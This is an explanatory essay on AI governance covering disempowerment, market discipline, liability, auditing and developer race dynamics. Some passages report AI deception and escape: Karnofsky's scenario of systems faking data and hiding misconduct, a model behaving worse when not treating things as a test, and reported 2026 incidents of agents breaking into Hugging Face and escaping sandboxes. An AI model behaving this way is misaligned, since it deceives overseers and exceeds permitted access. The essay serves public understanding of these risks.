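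They distinguish two ways people keep institutions on their side. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking and boycotting. The other is institutions' dependence on people, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. A customer can buy coffee because thousands of people find it worthwhile to grow, ship and serve it, and because she earns money doing work that somebody wants. Even a dictator depends on his soldiers and has to keep them content.

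The closest real-world parallel is the rentier state, which gets its money from oil or another resource instead of from taxing its people. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they have less reason to listen to everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues fear that income from AI could have the same effect, and that AI, unlike oil, could also replace the army and the civil service.

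Society could break down without any single disaster. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because a competitor is cutting costs that way. A ministry lets AI decide benefit claims. Parents see less reason to pay for training in work that AI will soon do, so fewer people are able to do it. Each decision makes sense for the people who make it, and anyone who holds back falls behind.

Culture could drift in the same way. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which has limited how destructive beliefs can become. If AI systems could keep such a belief alive and spread it, that limit would weaken.

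Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people are rich but have little say in what happens. In the more severe one, companies run by AI outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities, even though the economy is booming. They think this could plausibly end in human extinction. Extinction would take several more steps than the loss of influence, and the argument for each step is weaker.

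### Ownership, votes and faithful AI

One objection is that people would still own the machines. Someone with shares in an AI company doesn't need a wage, and a national fund could give shares to everyone. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or a basic income could keep people prosperous, but reply that owners might still leave the decisions to AI that works too fast for them to follow, and so lose control of their wealth. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces property rights. A government that no longer needed its citizens could take their shares or let the shares lose value.

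The vote may protect people even if governments no longer need their labour. Pensioners do little paid work, yet elected governments treat them well because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so resource wealth doesn't automatically corrupt a country that already has strong institutions. But Norway still needs its people's labour, and pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who would object if a government cancelled elections. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less, as politicians rely on AI to draft and explain laws and the police get better at stopping protests before they start. The vote is therefore most secure if people keep the jobs that let them stop a government from ignoring the result.

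Another hope is that everyone will have an AI that represents them faithfully. It could read every bill, notice when an official was breaking the rules and argue the case. Kulveit and colleagues argue that many AI systems can each do exactly what their users want while society as a whole moves toward an outcome nobody wants. Suppose a hundred firms each ask a faithful AI adviser whether to replace their staff. Each adviser correctly says yes, because one firm's wages make little difference to its own sales. But if all the firms do it, their customers can no longer afford what they sell.

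The same advisers could also help the firms negotiate a better arrangement, which is a good reply to Kulveit and colleagues. People often fail to cooperate because bargaining is slow and it is hard to know whom to trust, and AI might help with both. It would help less if a company could afford a thousand times as much AI as the citizen it was bargaining with.

The theory also depends on nobody interrupting the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose influence. People who are losing their jobs have a strong reason to interrupt it, and local protesters have already stopped some data centres. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken such resistance by lobbying governments and shaping public opinion, but they don't show that the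 companies would usually succeed.

"Gradual Disempowerment" admits that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the disempowerment it describes, and suggests starting by measuring it. Governments could record AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and track how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Those decisions would be hard to count, because a manager who approves everything the AI recommends would still be recorded as the decision-maker.

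## Can market forces make the transition safe?

Kulveit and colleagues blame competition for much of the disempowerment they fear, because a firm that keeps people in charge can lose business to one that doesn't. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, thinks competition makes technology serve people.

### The market case

The case for market forces starts with customers, who don't want to pay for a coding agent that deletes their company's files. A developer whose agents do this must fix them or lose the sale. Andreessen (2023) calls this market discipline in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where a seller either learns when buyers fail to turn up or goes out of business. This discipline works even if developers care only about money.

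Customers already seem cautious. In *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026) expect most firms to limit AI agents to assisting and advising people until there are routine ways to monitor them, deal with their failures and decide who is liable. The researchers all work for Microsoft, which sells such agents and would presumably benefit from faster adoption. If they are right, buyers are holding back some of the riskiest uses of AI without being legally required to.

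Selling AI early also exposes its faults while the model can't yet do much damage. When a developer releases a slightly better model every few months, millions of users try things no tester would think of. If it instead kept its work secret until it had a superintelligence, it would discover all the faults at once.

Andreessen also borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that knowledge of what people need, and of what is going wrong, is scattered among buyers and sellers, and no central office can collect it. A regulator writing rules for AI in hospitals knows less about wards than nurses do and less about AI than developers do. Competition lets many companies try different approaches, and it also spreads power. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, Andreessen would even let open-source AI spread without restriction. Someone planning a coup would then face opponents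 with their own AI.

Andreessen expects regulation to have the opposite effect. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) describes, he compared calls to regulate AI to the campaign for Prohibition. The "Baptists" in that campaign sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining America, while the "bootleggers" expected to get rich selling it illegally. In his view, today's bootleggers are the big AI companies. A safety rule that costs $20 million a year to follow barely affects a company with revenue of $20 billion, but would put most start-ups out of business. It is reasonable to worry about who will write the rules, but the big companies' motives don't show that the Baptists are wrong about the danger, and Andreessen's investments don't show that he is wrong about the benefits.

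Finally, he argues that delaying AI kills people, because AI could prevent deaths from disease and car crashes. He calls deaths that happen because somebody held AI back "a form of murder". Fortune (2023), reviewing the manifesto, asked about the lives that AI could end. Whether delay would save more lives than it loses depends on how dangerous AI is, so the deaths from delay can't by themselves settle whether to slow down.

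Andreessen cites William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of its economic value, and concludes that innovation is a kind of philanthropy. The figure could support a better argument, that companies will make good decisions about which models to release. Suppose a developer gets 2 per cent of the benefits of a new model and would also bear 2 per cent of any harm. Its gain from releasing the model is then a fiftieth of society's gain, so it would release the models that are worth releasing and withhold the rest. But the developer pays the whole cost of making a model safer and gets only a fiftieth of the benefit. Even on these assumptions, which favour the market, it would spend too little on safety before release.

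### Where the accelerationists disagree

The "patron saints" listed in Andreessen's manifesto include two pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. One of them, "Beff Jezos", is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The movement's founding texts, from 2022, describe the growth of intelligence as favoured by the laws of physics and express no particular loyalty to biological life. Andreessen, however, insists that the machines work for us and always will. If machines replaced people and went on to fill the galaxy, some supporters of e/acc could call that a success, but Andreessen presumably would not.

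Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded a company, Mechanize, that aims to automate the whole economy, think nobody has much choice about how technology develops. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream that a dam can hold back for a while but not stop from running into the valley. They point out that inventions tend to arrive soon after they become possible. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Societies with no contact also end up with similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility, much as Spain did.

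Barnett and his co-founders argue that people can give up a technology only if something else does the job nearly as well. America could largely stop building nuclear power stations because it had coal and gas. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them despite efforts to control them. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption and failed within five years. Human cloning looks like an exception, but they think it is too soon to tell, since cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

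Andreessen can't accept all of this. He closes his manifesto with the physicist David Deutsch's remark that the future is open and "not predetermined". The two sides also disagree about jobs. Barnett and colleagues expect machines to take over virtually all of them, and welcome it. Andreessen thinks comparative advantage will keep people working. This is the principle that even someone who is better than everyone at everything gains by buying most things from others. It suggests that there would still be something worth paying people to do, but it doesn't guarantee that they would earn enough to live on.

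Mechanize's evidence is better at showing what people will invent than when, or in what order. Despite their similarities to the Spanish, the Aztecs had no steel or guns, and they lost. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a powerful technology, which is what most advocates of caution are asking for. If ways of making vaccines within days arrived five years before AI that can design a virus, instead of five years after, the world might have the same technologies by 2060 either way, but many more people might have lived to use them. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago, who runs an AI start-up, similarly replies that societies can speed up some technologies relative to others.

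A technology can be inevitable without being safe. *Water Above the Ocean*, a response from another determinist, treats determinism as the reason to worry, because its author shares Kulveit and colleagues' fear of governments that no longer need their citizens' labour. Barnett and his co-founders weigh full automation against the loss of human jobs but don't consider the possibility of catastrophe. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes of this kind are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history of technology. That fits this dispute, since everyone involved knows that Hall and Héroult made the same discovery.

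### Visible and hidden safety

The case for relying on markets depends on customers noticing danger, which they do much better in some industries than others. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, and sales never recovered. Other manufacturers studied what had gone wrong and built safer aircraft. Nielsen concludes that markets supply safety well when a danger affects the customer quickly and obviously. He sees the same process in AI, where companies have put great effort into training chatbots not to be offensive or useless.

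Even the Comet got some help from the state. After two more broke up in the air in 1954, British government scientists put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly changed the pressure until the metal failed. The manufacturer's rivals could then read the results of a public inquiry.

Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over people who had no part in the sale. Nielsen's examples include leaded petrol, asbestos and carbon dioxide. Economists call such harms externalities, but Nielsen finds the word too narrow because some of the harm falls on the buyers, who can't see it.

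Refrigerators show where market forces improve safety and where they fall short. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers replaced it with chemicals called CFCs, which were safer for customers. Nobody understood for decades that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and no customer had a reason to pay extra for a fridge that didn't damage it. Governments solved that problem by treaty. Business interests still mattered, because DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had been looking for substitutes for more than ten years and stood to profit from the change. Nielsen wonders whether the treaty would have succeeded if DuPont had fought it.

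He fears that AI will repeat this pattern. Training a model to be polite and helpful makes it safer for the customer and easier to sell. The revenue then pays for more capable models, whose dangers buyers may not see. He also doubts that safety-minded employees can change this from inside, because the fastest-growing companies dominate in the long run, and they will keep the kinds of safety that help them grow.

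Holden Karnofsky imagines something worse in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. At first, companies sell AI for customer service and train it to stop giving false or abusive answers. Complaints fall, and people say the market has taken care of safety. Years later, much more capable systems fake research data to win approval, or steal money when told to earn it. The companies again penalise whatever they catch, and they see fewer incidents, but this time because the training has taught the systems to avoid detection. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed clean because he was good at hiding his drug use.

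Suppose an AI cheats on 100 of every 10,000 tasks and its developer catches 80 of those cases. After retraining, the developer catches four. The AI may now cheat only five times, or it may cheat ninety times and hide it well. The incident chart and the sales figures would look the same either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers stopped it from treating its situation as a test, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

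Some hidden failures eventually come out. In Karnofsky's story, people discover that a supposedly better algorithm doesn't work, and a company that sold such an algorithm would lose customers, though late. But market discipline can't help with a failure that people discover only after nobody can switch the system off.

### Why firms may adopt a risky technology too fast

Private firms can move faster than is good for society, even when everyone knows there may be a danger. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models many industries deciding when to adopt a new technology that raises productivity but may do serious harm. In the model, society learns more about the potential harm over time.

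In a simplified version with invented figures, an industry would earn 10 by using the technology this year. There is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is harmful, and everyone will know by next year whether it is. If it is, an industry that has already adopted it couldn't easily switch back and would cause harm of 100. Adopting now is worth 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −10, to society, so the industry should wait. But if the firms would bear only a fifth of the harm, adopting now is worth 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 6, to them, so they go ahead.

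The loss comes from being unable to reverse adoption. If firms could drop the technology as soon as it proved harmful, there would be much less reason to wait. In the full model, the best policy is usually to adopt slowly at first and then faster, as time passes without a disaster and people grow more confident.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if its possible damage is large and grows in proportion to its productivity, a result they call paradoxical. A rough explanation is that most of the gains from a fast-improving technology come later, so a patient society can wait for them, while an early mistake does more damage because the technology is so powerful. Andreessen draws the opposite conclusion from rapid progress, that each month of delay means a greater loss. Either view could be right for a given technology, depending on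 whether the damage would be large and hard to undo.

A single tax on the technology helps but generally isn't enough. Suppose a second industry would earn 4 from adopting now and could cause harm of only 10. Adoption would then be worth 4 − 0.2 × 10, or 2, to society, so the industry should go ahead. But a tax has to be above 6 to make the first industry wait, and that would stop the second one too. Quartz reports that Acemoglu and Lensman suggest combining a tax with limits on particular uses. Their model can't be used to set those limits, because nobody knows the real figures.

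Defenders of the market could answer that people learn about a technology mostly by using it, so waiting may teach them nothing. This is a good argument for letting a few firms try a risky use under supervision, but a weaker one for letting everyone try it at once, since people would learn nearly as much from trying it in a hundred hospitals as in ten thousand.

### A company that cannot pay for what it might do

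Courts already make companies pay for some of the harm they cause, which gives companies a reason to be careful. This works less well as the harm gets larger.

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and its next model carries a 1 per cent risk of causing $50 trillion in harm, close to half of what the world produces in a year. The expected harm is $500 billion. The company could halve the risk by spending $100 billion. That would reduce the expected harm by $250 billion, so for society the spending is well worth it.

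But the company can't lose more than it has. Halving the risk cuts its chance of losing $1 trillion by half a percentage point, which is worth $5 billion. Spending $100 billion to save $5 billion makes no sense for its shareholders, even if the law makes the company liable for every dollar of harm. The company would have to be worth $20 trillion before the spending paid for itself.

If the possible harm were $500 billion instead, the company could pay in full. Halving the risk would then be worth $2.5 billion to both society and the company, so the company would have reason to spend as much on it as society would want. Liability therefore suits accidents that a developer could survive. If the $50 trillion disaster would ruin the company with or without a lawsuit, liability doesn't add even the $5 billion incentive, because the shareholders already stood to lose everything.

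The $5 billion figure assumes that the company's leaders care only about the share price. They may also want to survive, which would give them a reason to spend more on safety. But if the company raised its prices to pay for the extra safety, its customers could switch to a cheaper rival and would be in as much danger as before, which is one reason developers race.

### Strict liability, insurance and a tax on danger

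Several proposals try to close this gap while leaving the decisions to companies.

**Strict liability** means that a developer pays for the harm its AI causes even if it was careful. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which hardly anyone can define for AI. A California law that took effect in January 2026 moves slightly toward strict liability by barring companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it acted autonomously. Strict liability corrects externalities when the victim can be identified and the company responsible can pay. It does little about harm spread over millions of people, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news, and nothing about damage beyond what the company can pay.

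To address that last problem, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award very large punitive damages when an accident does modest harm but could easily have been a catastrophe, so that companies pay for the disaster while they still can. Suppose the company in the example also has a 20 per cent chance of a smaller accident, and the same $100 billion of safety work would halve that chance. If a court could take the whole company over the smaller accident, the work would reduce the company's expected losses by another 10 per cent of $1 trillion, or $100 billion. The work would then be just about worth its cost to the company. But few judges would be willing to wind up a trillion-dollar company over an accident that killed nobody, and the method works only if a smaller accident happens first.

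Compulsory insurance would put an insurer's money at risk, giving it a reason to inspect developers' work and charge careless ones more. This has worked before. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because faulty electrical equipment was burning down buildings they had insured. Fires are common, so insurers could see which precautions worked, but they can't learn in the same way from a disaster that has never happened.

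The potential losses are also too large for insurers to cover. For the safety work in the example to be worth its cost to the company, the company and its insurers together would need to have $20 trillion at stake. Reinsurers, the firms that insure insurance companies, have had less than $1 trillion in capital worldwide in recent years. A 1957 law requires American nuclear power stations to carry insurance, but the industry's total cover for an accident is about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about losses above that. Compulsory insurance corrects externalities of moderate size, especially those caused by small developers that would otherwise go bankrupt and leave their victims with nothing.

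**A danger tax** avoids the problem of bankruptcy by charging the company before anything goes wrong. For a 1 per cent risk of $50 trillion in harm, the tax would be $500 billion. Halving the risk would cut the tax by $250 billion, so the company would be willing to spend $100 billion to do it. If it couldn't afford the remaining tax, it would have to drop the model. That is the right result unless the model would bring society more than $250 billion in benefits that the company can't charge for.

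The government would need to know the risk, though. If it put the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent, halving the risk would save the company only $25 billion in tax, and the company wouldn't bother. The tax works only if the estimate is at least 0.4 per cent. Nielsen thinks such taxes are worth trying, but he shows that estimating the damage is hard even for carbon dioxide, which is easy to measure. The Obama administration put the damage from a tonne at about $50, the Trump administration at less than $10 and the Biden administration at more than $200. He suggests starting with narrower harms, such as security flaws. He adds that a tax on AI would also make harmless users pay for what a few bad ones might do.

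### Private auditors

All these measures work better if someone outside the company knows how dangerous its AI is. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested in 2019 that private firms could do much of this assessment. The government would set a goal, such as a maximum acceptable risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking AI, and the government would only have to oversee the regulators. This addresses Hayek's point better than a government rulebook would, because private regulators could pay for expertise and change their methods quickly.

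California legislators have taken up parts of the idea. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess their models for catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to hire any. An early version of another bill, SB 813, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given those models' developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but it would also weaken liability in cases where an auditor had missed something.

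An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to overlook problems. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies paid by banks gave top grades to bundles of bad mortgages. But this conflict of interest can be reduced. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment on factories whose auditors had been reporting pollution as just within the legal limit. For some of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and double-checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

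AI auditors would also need the right to publish what they find, which METR only partly had at Anthropic. And it is much harder to tell whether an AI is behaving well or hiding bad behaviour than to measure pollution in a chimney.

Auditing can reveal hidden dangers so that customers, insurers and courts can respond, but it doesn't make the company pay for harm to other people. Even if an audit accurately showed that a model had a 1 per cent chance of doing $50 trillion in harm, its developer would still have only a $5 billion incentive to spend $100 billion on safety.

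### Bargaining by AI agents

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could often deal with externalities by bargaining, provided that the law was clear about who had which rights and that bargaining took little time and money. It usually takes too much of both, but AI might reduce that. Rothschild and colleagues describe a future market in which everyone has a personal agent that constantly searches, compares and negotiates with companies' agents. They have shopping in mind, but the same agents could bargain over harm.

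Suppose a data centre's noise costs each of its 10,000 neighbours $200, or $2 million in total, and the owner could silence it for $1 million. If organising the neighbours takes $150 per person in time and legal fees, reaching a deal costs $1.5 million, which is more than the $1 million the deal would gain. If an AI agent can organise them for $1 per person, the deal is worth making. Agents could correct many local externalities like this one, which are too small to justify a lawsuit and too specific to be covered by legislation.

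The trillion-dollar company is a harder case. Halving its risk would cost $100 billion, or $12.50 for each of the world's 8 billion people, and would spare each of them about $31 in expected harm. In principle, everyone's agents could pool the money. But a person who doesn't pay is protected just as well, and a faithful agent would tell her so. It would help if the agents agreed that nobody pays unless enough others do, but each would still have a reason to hold out and let others make up the number. The prospect of a $100 billion payment might also lead a company to delay becoming safer.

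Giving everyone a legal right not to be endangered would stop companies from charging people for safety. But a developer would then need agreements from all 8 billion people, and any one of them could hold out for an enormous sum. Future generations have no agents to negotiate for them. Rothschild and his colleagues expect that large platforms, if left alone, will keep agents inside closed systems that lock users in. Your agent might then work for the company it is supposed to be negotiating with.

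### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would pursue safety by choosing which technologies to build. In *My techno-optimism*, his 2023 reply to Andreessen, he agreed that technology has been enormously good for people and that delaying it does great harm. But he thought AI was different from other inventions, and that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. His alternative, d/acc, is to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

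Some of his examples are ordinary. Better ventilation and air filters slow the spread of every airborne disease, whether it arose naturally or was released deliberately. Testing sewage can reveal an outbreak early. Software proved mathematically to be free of certain flaws is harder to break into. Local power supplies help people get through a war or a grid failure.

Defences have an advantage over every measure discussed so far, because they don't require anyone to know who is dangerous or to make them pay. A filter works even against a virus from a bankrupt company or a hostile state. If $100 billion of defences halved the damage in the example from $50 trillion to $25 trillion, expected harm would fall by $250 billion, the same as if the company had halved the risk, and the company wouldn't have to cooperate.

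Markets will fund only some defensive technology. A bank buys secure software because it would bear the losses from a break-in. A school that filters its air also protects the pupils' grandparents, but they don't pay for the filter, so schools will buy too few. Defensive technology reduces the harm that externalities do, but it is underfunded because it has a beneficial externality of its own. Buterin has long promoted new ways to fund such public goods, and has given a lot of his own money to them. Governments could also buy the filters.

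It is often hard to tell which technologies are defensive. The AI that found thousands of security flaws for Anthropic could help a company repair its software or a criminal attack it, depending on which of them found the flaws first. Nielsen is more afraid of what he calls dominant recipes for ruin, which are cheap and simple ways to cause a catastrophe that no defence can stop. Nobody knows whether any exist. If they do, the only protection is for nobody to discover them, and faster progress of any kind makes discovery more likely.

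Buterin doesn't think defence would be enough against a superintelligence that arrived soon. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he proposed liability rules and, if those proved too weak, a mechanism that could cut the world's supply of large-scale computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two to gain time. He would build it into the hardware so that no single country controlled it, but the major powers would still have to agree to install it.

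## Why do developers race when many of them say they would rather slow down?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all called for slower AI development, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. By the middle of November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released a stronger model. A race here is a contest in which each developer takes more risk than it would choose alone because it fears falling behind. The executives may have been insincere, but developers can end up racing even if all their leaders sincerely want to slow down.

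### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, both want to build superintelligence first, and each can be careful or rush. The numbers here are invented. The winner gets 100 and the loser 20, but both get 0 if there is a disaster. The risk of disaster is 5 per cent if both are careful, 20 per cent if one rushes and 35 per cent if both do. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a developer that rushes beats a careful rival 90 per cent of the time.

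If both are careful, each has an average prize of 60 (halfway between 100 and 20) and a 95 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected payoff is 57. If A rushes alone, its average prize rises to 92 (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20) and its chance of avoiding disaster falls to 80 per cent, so its expected payoff is 73.6. The table gives A's expected payoffs in this game and two variants.

| What A and B do | Original game | Loser gets 80 | Disaster counts as −200 |
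|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 57 | 85.5 | 47 |
| A rushes, B is careful | 73.6 | 78.4 | 33.6 |
| A is careful, B rushes | 22.4 | 65.6 | −17.6 |
| Both rush | 39 | 58.5 | −31 |

In the original game, A does better by rushing, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both rush and expect 39 each, although they could have had 57.

A can therefore sincerely say that it would like everyone to slow down. But a developer planning to cheat would say the same, because it would benefit even more from having a careful rival. B learns nothing from the statement unless A also does something that a cheat would lose too much by doing.

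In both variants, care is the better choice whatever the rival does. With the other numbers unchanged, this is true whenever the loser gets more than about 62. Second place in the software business can be worth a lot, and the leading AI companies are nearly level. But a developer that expects AI to start improving itself may think second place will soon be worth very little. Anthropic seems to think so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October share prospectus as claiming that its business will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve self-improving AI.

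Being careful also becomes the better choice if a disaster is valued below about −111. Developers may still race, even though their executives would die in an extinction like everyone else, partly because they disagree about the risk. Suppose a disaster counts as −200, but A believes the chance of one is only 10 per cent if it alone rushes. A then expects 62.8 (0.9 × 92 − 0.1 × 200) from rushing past a careful rival, compared with 47 from being careful too, so A's optimism is enough to put everyone in danger.

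### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI between any number of teams. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the level of safety the team chose. If the AI is not safe, it causes a disaster for everyone.

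A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, except that skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum *m*. With *n* teams, each one's best choice of safety level, given what the others do, is

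*s* = *m* / (*n* × *e*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. When *m* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Four teams choose 0.25, and the chance rises to 75 per cent. If two teams had half as much enmity, they would take every precaution. They would also do so if *m* were 2, because differences in skill would then decide more of the race and cutting corners would gain less.

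The teams become more dangerous when they know more about one another. If everyone's skill is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. For example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead, with *e* at 0.5, chooses 0.4. If it were any more careful, the runner-up, knowing the exact gap, would do better to drop enough precautions to overtake it. With *m* and *e* at 1, these formulas give two teams a 67 per cent average chance of disaster when skill is public, compared with 50 per cent when no team knows anyone's skill, including its own.

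This result complicates the case for openness. Public scoreboards now rank AI models to within a few points, which is close to the dangerous case. But hiding capabilities would leave governments and the public with less warning. The result also concerns knowledge of rivals' skill, whereas knowing that a rival is taking precautions could have the opposite effect.

The model is very simple, with one race, one finish, no customers and no government, and it assumes that a winner who takes no precautions will certainly cause a disaster. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum that included Armstrong, a reader suggested that developers might need some kinds of safety just to make an AI that works. That would limit how careless a winner could be, though AI can work well enough to sell long before it is safe enough to trust with a country's power grid.

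### When developers can cooperate

Companies in other industries also hurry to be first, but drug companies don't generally compete by skipping safety trials. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think the likeliest reason is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, give five conditions that make it easier for AI developers to cooperate on safety while still competing on everything else:

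- They trust one another to be careful.
- They gain a lot if everyone is careful (the 57 in the original game).
- A developer that is careful alone doesn't lose much (the 22.4).
- A developer that rushes alone doesn't gain much (the 73.6).
- They all do badly if everyone rushes (the 39).

Trust makes no difference in the original game, because rushing pays even against a rival that is certain to be careful. It starts to matter once something reduces the gain from rushing alone. Suppose customers punish a developer that rushes while they have a careful alternative, and this costs it 20. Rushing alone is then worth 53.6. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will be careful, A should be careful when

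57*p* + 22.4(1 − *p*) > 53.6*p* + 39(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* has to be above 0.83. If the punishment costs 30 instead, 0.55 is enough. A modest penalty can therefore do a lot of good, as long as the developers also have some reason to believe one another.

They might get that reason from an industry body, but such bodies have a mixed record. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

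Cooperation is also easier when developers expect to compete again. A company that releases a new model every few months can respond to a rival's recklessness in the next round, so both companies have something to lose by cheating. But Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid progress makes the race more like a game played once, because there may be no next round that matters.

Developers that pause also fall further behind their rivals as AI does more of the research. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, imagines OpenAI stopping for a month. Rivals that rely on human researchers would gain about a month. A rival whose AI can do all the work of AI research might gain several months, because its AI would keep improving during the pause. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed suggests this has begun. A developer that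 paused completely would fall behind a company moving at that rate by about two days of progress at the old pace for each day it stopped. Developers will probably find it easier to slow down together if they start soon.

### What happens when people play the race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators observed in 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams run AI companies and governments in an imagined future. Unlike the formulas, the game allows people to talk, make deals and get angry.

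Races tended to make the game's world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but found them hard to maintain. Two developers playing the original game once would have no reason to keep such agreements. Theft of rivals' technology came up repeatedly, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a session. In sessions that ended well, teams had usually cooperated despite strong reasons to compete.

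These are facilitators' impressions, not experimental results, and the game's designers were already worried about races. Players also have no shareholders and lose nothing if their imaginary company fails. The sessions are still useful evidence of something the formulas leave out: people who can talk to one another do try to stop racing, but they have trouble trusting the deals they make.

### What the companies promised

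Developers' written promises have become easier to escape when a rival is close. In 2018 OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, OpenAI was promising low enmity towards at least some rivals.

In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Rodriguez summarizes the clause as saying that if someone else cuts corners, OpenAI might have to as well. This describes the incentive fairly but leaves out the conditions. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

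A clause like this can encourage caution. Suppose B knows that A will be careful for as long as B is, and will rush as soon as B does. In the original game, B can then expect 57 from being careful and only 39 from rushing, instead of 73.6, so it should be careful. But the threat works only if A can quickly tell when B is rushing and B knows exactly what A will count as rushing. OpenAI's clause lets OpenAI decide which safeguards count as "comparable". A developer that wanted to rush anyway could use a rival's behaviour as an excuse.

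Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI by pledging to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's report at the time, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to Armstrong and his co-authors' prediction that a leader takes as much care as its lead allows. The leading companies' public models are so close together that Anthropic's condition for pausing would rarely be met.

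### What the companies did

From the promises alone, one would have expected no pauses in 2026. Yet both companies stopped some of their work that summer.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what it monitors, and that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued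 during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. There is no sign that the two companies coordinated, and each was responding to incidents involving its own models. But their precautions overlapped, so neither company was acting entirely alone.

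In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

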